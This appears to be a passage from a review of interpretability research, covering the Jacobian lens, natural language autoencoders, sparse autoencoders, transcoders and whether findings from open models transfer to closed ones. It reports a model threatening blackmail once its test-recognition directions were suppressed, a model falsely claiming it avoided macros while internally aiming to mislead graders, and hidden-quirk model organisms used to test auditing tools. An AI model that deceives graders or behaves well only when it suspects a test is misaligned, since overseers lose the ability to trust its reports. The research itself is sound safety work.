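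The Jacobian lens corrects for this by measuring how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives that records the effect of every entry of one vector on every entry of another. The researchers calculate it for the current token and all later ones and average the results over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right] \quad (t' \ge t), \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

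The model uses the matrix $W_U$ to score possible next tokens. The result is a ranking of the words that the activation tends to make the model write, immediately or later.

Averaging across many prompts separates a concept from its use in a particular prompt. Suppose a direction in the activations represents spiders. Strengthening it would make "eight" more likely in a question about legs, but not in a text about webs or insects. The average therefore keeps the effect on "spider" but loses most of the effect on "eight".

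Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answers "8", and "spider" appears in the lens although neither the question nor the answer contains the word. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the ant direction, the model answered "6". Replacing the France direction with the China direction changed its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency, so the model seems to use one representation of the country for all four questions.

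Other behaviour did not depend on these directions. When the researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage, the model named French as the language and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), removing the most active of these directions reduced multi-step reasoning to almost nothing but left fluency and simple classification roughly intact. The researchers compare this division to global workspace theory in neuroscience, in which information becomes consciously accessible when many parts of the brain can use it. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

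They also used the lens for auditing. When Sonnet 4.5 read the emails in the blackmail test, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before the model had written anything, and it never threatened blackmail. When the researchers suppressed the directions for these words and related ones, it sometimes did. This suggests that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the test. However, suppressing a word's direction also makes the model less likely to write that word, so the change may be partly because the model was less able to discuss its suspicions.

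The lens can only identify concepts that correspond to a single token. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words, and the reader has to connect them. The readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Well-practised behaviour can also bypass the directions that the lens reads, as the Spanish example shows, so Gurnee and colleagues do not think the lens alone can detect every harmful plan.

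### How long publication took

The table gives the time from each model's release to the study's publication. For Chinchilla, which DeepMind never released, the starting point is the paper that introduced the model.

| Model and method | Model released | Study published | Delay | Withheld | Released instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 70B, circuit analysis | March 2022 (announced) | July 2023 | 16 months | Weights | Model size and architecture |
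| Claude 3 Sonnet, SAEs | March 2024 | May 2024 | 2 months | Weights, model size, SAEs | Examples of latents |
| GPT-4, SAE | March 2023 | June 2024 | 15 months | Weights, model size, SAE | Code, SAEs for GPT-2 small, viewer for GPT-4 latents |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, circuit tracing | Late 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Weights, model size, transcoder | Method and example graphs; later an open library |
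| Claude Opus 4.6, NLA | February 2026 | May 2026 | 3 months | Weights, model size, NLA | Code, NLAs for several open models |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Jacobian lens | September 2025 | July 2026 | 9 months | Weights, model size | Code, prompts, demonstration on open models |

The median delay is seven months, with no clear trend. These delays do not measure how long the companies had the methods before publishing them. Anthropic was already using NLAs before it released Opus 4.6, so it had the tool for at least three months before describing it.

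Some findings reach the public sooner, in system cards, the reports on abilities and safety tests that Anthropic publishes when it releases a model. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model than Opus 4.6, has an example from an NLA. The model was told not to use macros in a program, but it used one and added a line stating that it had not. The NLA's descriptions referred to misleading whoever graded the work, although the model's written output did not. The system card came out before the paper that explained the method in detail.

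The table includes only work that the companies chose to publish. Nobody outside the companies knows how many studies they have kept private or whether those would give a less favourable picture of the methods.

### Open versions of the new tools

Anthropic released its training code and natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for several open models, including the chat versions of Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Lin and Chanin (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders* how researchers can use these two models' NLAs through Neuronpedia. Each user can normally make 120 requests an hour, of up to 16 tokens each, so describing a 10,000-token conversation would take more than five hours. Neuronpedia has asked researchers to contribute NLAs for other models and better tests of their accuracy.

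The Jacobian lens is easier to reproduce. For one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, its matrix would have about 67 million entries, one-eighth the number of weights in a 32K SAE. Anthropic released the code and prompts. *JLence*, an independent project, rebuilt the method from its description and ran it on a laptop with Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models of up to 9 billion parameters.

Anthropic also gave an advance draft to Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind. He and two junior researchers tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 prompts to calculate the lens. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of invited responses by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, includes their results. A brief trial on a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters used four prompts and took about an hour on eight H200 processors.

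Their replication supported the central claim that a model holds intermediate steps in directions linked to words, but several of the detailed results were weaker. The multilingual experiments worked. On questions that require two facts, changing the final answer's direction had a stronger effect than changing the intermediate fact's, so those results do not clearly show step-by-step reasoning. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, and Nanda thinks mistakes in the replication or Qwen's weaker abilities may have been the cause.

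The group also found that Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared in the lens when Qwen processed ambiguous sentences such as puns, a result that was not in Anthropic's paper. Suppressing the corresponding directions made the model less likely to recognise the joke. The finding is preliminary, but it shows that outsiders can use the company's method to make their own discoveries.

### Why companies publish only part of the work

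Protecting trade secrets is an obvious reason for laboratories to withhold interpretability tools. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it did not disclose the model's size or architecture, citing competition and safety. Interpretability tools can reveal some of the same information. An SAE or a Jacobian lens, for example, would reveal the dimension of the model's activations. The verbaliser for Opus 4.6 is a retrained copy of the model, so releasing it would in effect release Opus 4.6 itself.

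Outsiders have no GPT-4 activations to put into the withheld SAE for GPT-4, so they could use it only to study the dictionary's directions and how they relate to one another. For most purposes, the viewer is more useful to them.

Companies may also worry about misuse. In the blackmail experiment, the same method that revealed that the model recognized a test also made it behave worse. Anyone who could change a model's activations might use such directions to weaken its safety training. But this risk mainly concerns models whose weights are available, and Anthropic published the method for those. Outsiders can't use it this way on a closed model because the company controls access to the activations.

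Preparing a release also takes effort, since somebody has to document the tools, fix errors and keep a demonstration running. That might explain why a small group does not release everything, but it explains a large company's choices less convincingly. The reinforcement learning for the Gemma NLA took less than two days on 16 processors.

In 2023, researchers debated whether interpretability work should be published. Opponents feared that a better understanding of neural networks would help companies build more powerful models faster than it helped anyone make them safe. Supporters replied that safety methods are of little use if only one company has them, and that outside criticism finds mistakes. One compromise was to decide case by case and share the riskier results privately first.

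Later work gives some support to the opponents' premise. NLAs helped Anthropic find faulty training data, and Alibaba's team used SAEs to reduce language mixing and repetition in Qwen models. Both are ordinary product improvements. Gurnee and colleagues also used their findings to develop a training method in which a model learned to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted. Interpretability can therefore change how companies train models, but these examples mostly made models more reliable rather than more powerful. Keeping the work secret would not have stopped the companies that discovered it from using it.

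### Can anyone check the results?

A more practical objection is that outsiders cannot check what the companies report about the inside of closed models. Anthropic chose the examples, ran the experiments and owns the product that the results describe. Outsiders cannot test whether different examples would have given less convincing results.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues address part of this by checking their findings with other methods, such as attribution graphs and searches of the training data. The faulty training examples are the strongest case, because the NLA's output pointed to something specific that the researchers then found. But the same company did both the original work and the checks.

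Outsiders can sometimes test a finding through the public API, at least when it concerns behaviour, but such tests can be unreliable. For the experiment with odd and even numbers, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that even the basic behaviour, giving an even number to earn the reward, did not seem to appear when they used the public API. They attribute this to small differences in how the system generates text. An outsider who tried to repeat the experiment would therefore probably fail at the first step and could not tell why without the company's explanation.

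The open versions let outside researchers test whether the method works, and the evidence that it does is fairly good. Chalnev independently developed a method very similar to NLAs at about the same time, and Nanda reproduced much of the Jacobian lens on Qwen. Nanda is a credible judge because he works for a competitor and was willing to report failures. But he had no access to Sonnet 4.5's internals, which anyone would need to confirm that its activations contained "fake" and "fictional" during the blackmail test, or that suppressing those directions made it threaten blackmail.

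## Do findings from open models hold for closed ones?

An outsider who wants to know how a closed model works usually has to study an open one instead. If the two models behave alike on a task, researchers may infer that the mechanism they found behind that behaviour in the open model also exists in the closed one. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, use the term "surrogate problem" for the question of when such inferences are justified.

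The inference depends on three assumptions. The two models must behave alike, including on inputs the researcher did not try. The behaviour must come from the closed language model itself and not from the product around it. Both models must also produce the behaviour by the same mechanism, at least at the level of detail in the claim. For example, "the model finds the name that occurs only once and copies it" could be true of both models even if "head 9 in layer 9 copies the name" is true of only one.

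### Is the behaviour really the same?

Michaelov and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot reliably establish how a closed model behaves, because the company can change the system behind the model's name. On a test of recognising prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions, and neither of those GPT-3.5 versions is still available. A downloaded open model stays the same. They conclude that closed models can be used for evaluations and comparisons "only in principle", if the company keeps fixed versions available and lets researchers separate the language model from the rest of the product. They advise using an open-weight model wherever possible.

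That advice does not help someone asking about a particular closed product, but it does suggest which conclusions need the fewest assumptions. Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for existence proofs, because a system that performs a task even once shows that the task is possible. The same reasoning applies to mechanisms. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small proves that a transformer can solve the indirect-object task in that way, even if closed models solve it differently.

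Chlenski and colleagues happened to measure how much a closed model drifted. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite five times on the same inputs to measure how deleting a sentence changed its answers, and the average correlation between runs was 1.000. The correlation with results from about two months earlier was 0.925, presumably because Google had changed something in the meantime. A change that small would not ruin a comparison with an open model, but a researcher could not have predicted its size.

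The assumption about shared mechanisms is harder to defend, because even one model may handle versions of the same task differently. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched separately for circuits on variants of a task, such as indirect-object sentences with three people. Across 136 pairs of variants, a circuit found on one variant often failed to explain the model's behaviour on the other. If one model can use different mechanisms for the same behaviour, similar answers from two models are weak evidence that they share a mechanism.

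### Leave-one-out attribution

Chlenski and colleagues, who work at Meta, tested how far agreement between models extends beyond their answers. They mainly used BoolQ, a set of passages with a true-or-false question about each. For an input $x$, they measured how strongly a model favours "true" by its log-odds, and then removed one part of the input at a time:

$$\ell(x) = \log P(\text{true}) - \log P(\text{false}), \qquad \Delta\ell_i = \ell(x) - \ell(x \text{ without part } i).$$

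The difference $\Delta\ell_i$ is the leave-one-out attribution of part $i$. Suppose two models are given a three-sentence passage about a museum and asked whether the museum opens on Mondays. Both give log-odds of −4, so each assigns "false" about 55 times the probability of "true".

| Sentence removed | Model A: new log-odds | Model A: attribution | Model B: new log-odds | Model B: attribution |
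|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The museum dates from 1911." | −3.9 | −0.1 | −4.1 | 0.1 |
| "It closes on Mondays." | −0.5 | −3.5 | −3.2 | −0.8 |
| "Guides give tours every day except Monday." | −3.4 | −0.6 | −1.0 | −3.0 |

Both models give exactly the same answer, but model A relies on the statement about closing and model B on the one about tours. The squared correlation ($r^2$) between their attributions is 0.01, which means that a straight-line relationship between the two sets accounts for 1% of the variation in either. Chlenski and colleagues use this measure for most of their comparisons.

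Log-odds are useful because an outsider can calculate them from an API that returns the probabilities of the likeliest tokens, and they also correspond to something inside the model. A model scores each token by multiplying its final vector $z$ by a direction for that token. Subtracting the scores for "true" and "false" leaves $\ell = z \cdot v$, where $v$ is the difference between the two directions. If removing a sentence changes the final vector by $\Delta z$, then

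$$\Delta\ell = \Delta z \cdot v = \lVert \Delta z \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert \cos(\Delta z, v).$$

An attribution depends on how much the final vector changes and on whether it changes in the direction that separates the two answers. Researchers can measure the two separately in an open model.

### What eleven models had in common

The study covered four Llama models, four from the Qwen 2.5 family, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers ran only the Qwen models and the smallest Llama themselves, so they could examine the internals of just those five. They left out Claude and the GPT-5 family because those models do not give users token probabilities. An outsider could estimate the probabilities by repeating each request, but at log-odds of −4 the less likely answer appears in only about 2% of replies, so testing each removed sentence would take hundreds of requests.

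The table gives the median $r^2$ between pairs of models on BoolQ. The first two rows cover all eleven models and the next three cover the five with accessible internals. The last row uses those five to predict the attributions of all the others.

| What the researchers compared | Removing sentences | Removing words |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction: log-odds of the answer | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Attribution: effect of each removal on the log-odds | 0.45 | 0.17 |
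| Average attention to each part of the input | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Size of the change in the final vector | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Alignment of that change with the answer direction | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| One model's attention against another's attributions | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Chlenski and colleagues write that models which agree on an answer often disagree on the reasons for it. When one model was open and the other closed, median agreement for sentences was 0.67 on predictions and 0.40 on attributions. Across all the datasets, prediction agreement exceeded attribution agreement in 360 of 385 comparisons.

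The researchers' further analysis complicates that summary. Two models that are usually right will both give high log-odds when the correct answer is "true" and low ones when it is "false", which produces a strong correlation even if different questions are hard for each. When the correct answer was "true", median agreement was 0.50 for predictions and 0.43 for attributions. When it was "false", the medians were 0.41 and 0.43. Among only the questions that both models got right, agreement was much higher for attributions (more than 0.5) than for predictions (about 0.2). The firmer result is that one model's attributions typically account for less than half of the variation in another's.

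Random variation explains little of this shortfall. The closed models' results varied slightly when the researchers repeated the experiment, but that variation alone would still allow an $r^2$ of 0.91. The observed agreement is also above chance. The median fell from 0.40 to 0.02 when the researchers shuffled attributions among passage sentences with similar positions and the same answers.

The models attended to the same parts of the input, yet one model's attention was almost useless for predicting which parts would change another's answer. Part of the reason is that attention is never negative, whereas attributions can be. When the researchers ignored the sign and predicted only the size of the effect, the median for average attention rose to 0.20, which is still low. The size of the internal change predicted the size of another model's attributions better, with a median of 0.43 when the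 researchers considered only passage sentences.

Chlenski and colleagues call the pattern an "access-validity inversion", because measurements that required access to the internals were stable but less informative about causes than deleting text. They did not test circuits, since they averaged attention over every head and layer (or took the maximum), which would hide the few heads that matter in a circuit like the one in GPT-2 small. They name activation patching and SAE features as next steps.

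A surrogate can work well on suitable inputs. Qwen 2.5 14B was the best open surrogate for GPT-4o. On the third of prompts where one sentence supported the answer most strongly, the passage sentence that most influenced Qwen was also the one that most influenced GPT-4o 82% of the time. Counting words shared with the question identified that sentence 63% of the time, and chance would do so 29% of the time. On the remaining prompts, Qwen matched GPT-4o 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the prompts on which it was reliable.

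How well one model stands in for another also depends on the kind of intervention. On a different dataset, the researchers reworded the system prompt instead of deleting text. GPT-4o's and GPT-4.1's answers were closely correlated ($r^2$ = 0.84), but the changes caused by the rewording were not ($r^2$ < 0.1). So even two closed models from the same company can be poor surrogates for each other.

### Features and circuits that recur

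Individual neurons rarely match between networks. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared every pair of neurons across five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed, using 100 million tokens. Only 1 to 5% of neurons were universal, meaning that they had a consistent counterpart in the other models. These neurons were usually interpretable, and some had recognisable functions, such as switching off an attention head. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that more than 80% of universal neurons stayed universal at later checkpoints, and that removing them made the models' predictions significantly worse. The few neurons that recur therefore seem to matter, but a finding about a randomly chosen neuron will probably not carry over even to a retrained copy of the same model.

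The evidence from SAE latents is more favourable. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reported similar arrangements of features in different language models, although it measured this on pairs of latents already matched for being active on the same tokens. Separately trained SAEs match only in part. Two SAEs for the same model can also differ, so a missing match may be due to the SAEs rather than a difference between the models.

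Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, avoided matching by training one dictionary for four models. The models have about a billion parameters each and come from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Each has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share one list of latents. The researchers fed them the same text, divided into segments that line up even though the models split text into tokens differently. During training, they selected the active latents using all four models jointly half the time. The other half, they used one randomly selected model to set the active latents for all four.

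The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as four separate SAEs. Latent values computed from Qwen3 explained 74% of the variance in Llama's activations, compared with 79% for values computed from Llama itself. However, all four models had helped to choose the active latents in this test. Among labels that passed an initial check for clarity, those written for the shared latents described their activity about as well as labels for the separate SAEs.

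This is good evidence that the four models represent many of the same things in ways that a simple translation can connect. But the training rewarded latents for reconstructing the activations of all four models, so it encouraged the agreement that the researchers found. Ognev and colleagues claim only that such a dictionary is possible for the models they tested, and note that researchers disagree about how far representations converge in general. They can add a new model without changing the dictionary, but they need that model's activations, so outsiders can't add a closed model.

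*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) reviews earlier evidence on circuits and finds substantial continuity across models. It cites the Chinchilla study, the recurring algorithms that Tigges and colleagues found in Pythia, and similarities between transformers and Mamba, a different type of network. But it concludes that researchers should not expect the same components in each model.

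Measurements of overlap suggest the same conclusion but are less dependable. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) matched circuit connections by their activity, then divided the number shared by two models by the number found in either. For modular arithmetic, overlap was 0.68 between GPT-2 and Llama and 0.82 between Llama models with 7 and 70 billion parameters. For WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, overlap was 0.38 and 0.67. No other group appears to have replicated these results. Overlap may also be a poor guide to whether a circuit works elsewhere. In the study of task variants, circuits that failed in both directions had a median overlap of 0.45, not far below the 0.54 for circuits that worked in both.

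The most direct evidence comes from mechanisms that a company found in a closed model and others then looked for in an open one. Gemma 2 2B, like Claude 3.5 Haiku, activated latents for Texas as an intermediate step in naming Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, and Nanda's group reproduced the central Jacobian-lens result on Qwen. Natural language autoencoders also work on open models, but that shows only that the method transfers, not that the models represent the same things. These comparisons start from a closed model, whereas outside researchers have to infer from open models to closed ones. They still show that some mechanisms occur in both, although the failed poetry and arithmetic experiments on Qwen suggest that the details may differ.

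### How architecture and training change what researchers find

Two models can use broadly the same mechanism but implement it with different numbers of components. *Architecture, Not Scale* counted how many attention heads must be removed to cause 80% of the possible damage to performance on a task. The table compares the two models closest in size.

| Task | Pythia 1.4B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
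| Indirect object | 2 heads | 1 head |
| Repeating a pattern (induction) | 22 heads | 6 heads |
| Recalling facts | 50 heads | 1 head |

A researcher who used Pythia to predict how easily fact recall can be disabled in Qwen would badly misjudge it. Attention design may not be the only cause of the difference, since the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method. The fact-recall tests also used different prompts, giving Pythia sentences to complete and Qwen questions to answer.

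The single decisive heads in the larger Qwen models may not be circuits in the usual sense. In the 1.5B and 7B models, they are in the first layer for both names and facts. Removing them could damage something the model needs for many kinds of text, and the experiment would then have found a weak point in the network rather than the mechanism for a particular task. Removing other heads as a check did not cause similar damage, but that does not rule out this possibility.

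Training can matter even when the architecture and the behaviour stay the same. Researchers often test whether a tool can uncover hidden behaviour by using a "model organism", a model deliberately trained to have an unusual habit. For *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 of these from OLMo 2 1B and the chat version of Gemma 3 1B. They used seven training methods to instil three harmless quirks, about Italian food, cake baking and military submarines. They tried to detect the quirks with four tools: steering, the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations.

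In each group of models with the same quirk, Szablewski and colleagues matched how often the models displayed it. The tools' results within a group still varied widely with the training method, so behaviour alone does not determine what a tool can find inside a model. Most researchers add a quirk by training a finished model further. Because OLMo's training data is public, the team could also mix the quirk into one stage of its normal chat training, which is closer to how a company's model might acquire a habit. Models made this way were always among the hardest to interpret with activation oracles and steering.

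Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 models to imitate the outputs of the first set, each starting from a different base model. Activation oracles identified the imitators' quirks in 16.3% of cases, compared with 41.1% for directly trained models of the same architecture. They suggest that ordinary quirk training uses unnatural-looking text, which leaves traces that tools can detect, whereas an imitator learns from the teacher's normal style of writing.

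Some other changes had smaller or less predictable effects. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference for the one quirk tested. Mixing in unrelated text made quirks harder for activation oracles to find in two of eight comparisons and easier in two, while in the other four they were about as easy to find as before. Switching from OLMo to Gemma sometimes changed which training methods produced the most readable models, so even the ranking of methods did not reliably transfer.

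These results concern how easily tools find a quirk, so they do not prove that the models use different mechanisms. The models were small, and none had a dangerous habit such as deception. Still, the results are a strong reason not to assume that a tool's success rate on an outsider's test model will hold for a closed model, whose habits come from a training process that outsiders cannot see or copy. The tools generally did best when researchers could compare the model with a version that lacked the quirk. Even the company that built a closed model rarely has such a version.

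### What it means for two models to share a mechanism

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) argues that researchers should specify which aspect of a finding they expect to generalise, and he proposes five such aspects.

| Aspect | Example of a general claim |
|---|---|
| Function | Many models have attention heads that continue repeated patterns |
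| Development | These heads appear after about 2 billion tokens of training |
| Position | They lie at a similar depth in each network |
| Relation | They depend on earlier heads that attend to the previous token |
| Configuration | Their weights or activations have a similar geometry |

Two components must at least share a function to count as the same mechanism, and the other aspects can strengthen the case. Trott considers induction heads the most promising candidate, since earlier studies support the first four aspects. He argues that this is to be expected because continuing repeated sequences is directly useful for predicting text, which every language model learns to do. Mechanisms that researchers define in terms of human concepts may not be useful in this way.

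He examined how heads that attend to the previous token develop and where they form, using nine random seeds for each of four Pythia sizes between 14 and 410 million parameters. In nearly all of these models, the heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, and a single curve accounted for 95% of the variation in how they developed. Their location was less predictable. In the smallest model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

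The timing may match partly because all these models learned from the same collection of text. In Xu's comparison, OLMo's induction circuit appeared about ten times later than Pythia's, which suggests that timing does not generalise as well across model families. Trott also identified the heads only by where they attend and did not check what they contribute to the model's predictions.

One objection is that automated tools could soon find circuits in any new model, so researchers would not need to generalise from one model to another. Trott replies that they would still need a theory to make sense of the results. A more practical reply is that outsiders could not run these tools on closed models.

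### Which claims transfer best

Claims about simple functions have the best support. An outsider who finds attention heads that copy earlier text in several open families can reasonably expect a closed transformer to have them too, because such heads recur across seeds, sizes and families. DeepMind also found heads that copy an answer's letter in the closed model Chinchilla. Claims that a model represents a common concept or passes through an obvious intermediate step come next. *SharedSAE* found many shared features in four families, and the Texas step appeared in both Haiku and Gemma. But the shared-dictionary evidence comes from small models, and finding a plausible step in one model does not rule out a second route in another.

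Claims about which part of the input matters can transfer when one sentence clearly settles the answer. If the closed model's API provides token probabilities, the researcher can test such a claim by deleting the sentence from that model's input too. Chlenski and colleagues recommend measuring the agreement between models instead of assuming it. Comparisons seem to transfer somewhat better than exact amounts, but not always. In *What, Where, and How* (2026), the amount of circuitry that programming languages share differed between code models, but the ranking was the same. In the model-organism study, however, the rankings of training methods often changed.

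Findings about particular neurons or attention heads, or about how many heads a circuit has, transfer poorly, and so do the success rates of monitoring and auditing tools. Inferring that a closed model lacks a mechanism because an open model lacks it is even riskier, since the closed model may have abilities that the open one never developed. None of these studies tested whether mechanisms for deception or other dangerous behaviour recur across models. Researchers can use an open model to decide what to look for in a closed one, but someone with access to the closed model's internals has to check any safety claim about it.

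## What have outsiders contributed by working on open models?

Outsiders have used open models to develop methods that companies later adopted and to make discoveries about the open models themselves. However, open models are a weak basis for detailed claims about a particular closed model.

### What researchers do with open weights

The broadest evidence on how researchers use open models comes from *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The researchers reviewed the most-cited papers that mention any of eight popular model families, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, in the title or abstract. Of roughly 550 papers from 2019 to 2024, 258 used a model in a way that required its weights. The researchers also collected 137 papers that used closed models.

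| Use of an open model | Share of the 258 papers | Possible through a closed model's API? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | In a limited form |
| Examining internals | 27% | Barely |
| Compressing the model | 27% | No |
| Other modifications | 16% | No |
| Continued pretraining on large datasets | 8% | No |
| Combining models | 8% | No |
| Testing hardware | 1% | No |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers did several of these things. By contrast, the papers on GPT-4 and Claude 3 relied on prompting. Miller and colleagues had to search separately for papers that fine-tuned a closed model, and found eight. OpenAI's fine-tuning API returned a few training statistics but nothing about the model's internals. OpenAI also changed the API twice during the project, once halving the amount of data users could upload.

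Of the open-model papers, 87% had at least one author at a university and 50% had one at a company. About 65% had an author in the United States and 38% had one in China. But not all the company authors were outsiders. In one paper, Meta researchers increased the length of text that Meta's own Llama 2 could handle.

The sample cannot show how much AI research depends on weights, because Miller and colleagues left out papers that only prompted an open model. It is also a limited measure of interpretability research, because the 27% of papers counted as examining internals (about 70) include work on attacks that use a model's gradients, and the eight model families do not include Pythia, OLMo or Gemma. Some of the most influential papers were not about interpretability. One of these, a 2022 paper by university researchers, used GPT-2 to test a faster way of computing attention. It has more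 than 2,000 citations, and at least seven other papers in the sample used its algorithm.

### Transcoders

Transcoders, sparse networks that imitate an MLP, show how an idea can pass between companies and outsiders. Before Dunefsky and colleagues studied them, Adly Templeton of Anthropic and colleagues had proposed the idea, and so had Li, Marks and Mueller in a public code library, but neither group had explored it in detail. A conversation with Joshua Batson, also of Anthropic, prompted Dunefsky and colleagues to try it.

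Dunefsky was at Yale and Chlenski at Columbia. Grants paid for their work, and Yale supplied the computing power. To test whether transcoder latents were as easy to understand as SAE latents, they mixed 50 of each from Pythia-410M and judged them without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents. The samples are too small to show that transcoder latents are easier to understand, but the results give no sign that they are harder.

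Dunefsky and colleagues published their work on transcoders in June 2024. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used transcoders that span several layers to trace computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They describe the core logic of their graphs as "essentially the same" as that of Dunefsky and colleagues. Batson was the senior author, and his co-authors included Hoagy Cunningham, who had led the 2023 study of SAEs in Pythia before joining Anthropic. In December 2025, Google released transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3, and the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025) credits Dunefsky and colleagues.

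Anthropic made less use of general connections between latents, the feature that had mattered most to the outsiders. A researcher who sees a latent for Polish surnames activate a later latent on one prompt can't tell from that prompt whether English surnames would activate the later latent too. With transcoders, one latent's direct contribution to another at the same token is the earlier latent's activation, which depends on the prompt, multiplied by the dot product of the two latents' directions, which is the same for every prompt. The dot product therefore describes a connection in the model as a whole, and Dunefsky and colleagues developed their method mainly to obtain it. Ameisen and colleagues also examined such connections and used them to study addition, but most of their paper is about single prompts. They found that the general connections were often harder to interpret than graphs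 for single prompts, because many of them are interference.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs are a clearer example of outsiders' work reaching a company. In these SAEs, the first latents must reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, March 2025) presented the method, with funding from Lightspeed Grants and AI Safety Support. The researchers wanted to reduce absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on some inputs it should cover.

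The main test of the Matryoshka SAE used 65,536 latents at one layer of Gemma 2 2B. The researchers trained probes to detect a token's first letter, then measured how often the latent for a letter failed to activate because a latent for a specific word activated instead. This absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for an ordinary SAE with the same average number of active latents. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per letter, compared with three for the ordinary SAE. However, it explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70% instead of 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

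Google used a version of this training for Gemma Scope 2, which McDougall and colleagues released on 19 December 2025. In its announcement, Google DeepMind gave the evidence on absorption as the reason. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that even with this method, different training runs may not find the same useful latents.

Bussmann and colleagues also relied on earlier company research, using a variant of OpenAI's TopK rule to choose active latents and keeping OpenAI's extra training task for dead latents. Automated labelling also spread mainly from a company to outsiders. OpenAI introduced it for GPT-2's neurons in 2023, and in July 2024 the non-profit EleutherAI published an open-source version for SAE latents. Bussmann and colleagues followed both approaches when they had GPT-4o mini label 1,000 latents and test the labels.

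### Does the model recognise a name?

Released sparse autoencoders let outsiders study a model without first spending months training their own. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used Gemma Scope in *Do I Know This Entity?* to study why language models sometimes invent facts and sometimes admit that they don't know. The two lead authors were at universities in Barcelona and Zurich.

They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked Gemma 2 models for facts about each one. If a model got at least two facts right, they counted the name as known to it. If it got all of them wrong, they counted the name as unknown, and they dropped the cases in between. Then they looked for latents that were active on the last token of unknown names but not of known ones, or the reverse. A latent's score for unknown names was

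$$s = (\text{share of unknown names that activate it}) - (\text{share of known names that activate it}).$$

For each of the four types of name, they calculated the difference between how often a latent was active on unknown names and on known ones, then ranked latents by their lowest score. Suppose a latent is active on 90% of unknown players and 5% of known ones, but on 40% of unknown songs and 30% of known ones. Its scores are 0.85 and 0.10, so it ranks low. Ranking by the lowest score filters out latents like this one, which may only be detecting obscure athletes. The best latents separated known from unknown names in all four types and were in the middle layers. The top latent for unknown names in Gemma 2 2B was active on two made-up names, "Michael Joordan" and a supposed Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

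Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these latents affect behaviour by putting 100 questions about unknown names of each type to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B.

| Change to the model | Effect |
|---|---|
| Strengthen the latent for unknown names | The model refused almost every question |
| Strengthen the latent for known names | Refusals became slightly less common |
| Edit the weights so that nothing can write in the unknown-name direction | Refusals became much less common |

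Strengthening the latent for unknown names also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. When the researchers strengthened the latent for known names, the model invented an answer about a player who doesn't exist. Changes this large, about twice the length of the activation, might well disrupt the model on their own, so the researchers strengthened ten random latents by the same amount for comparison. The result from editing the weights is also reassuring, because that experiment adds nothing to the activations.

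The attention heads that retrieve facts about a name are part of the explanation. They attended less to unknown names than to known ones. Strengthening the unknown-name latent made them attend less even to familiar names, which could keep the model from retrieving facts it has learned about them.

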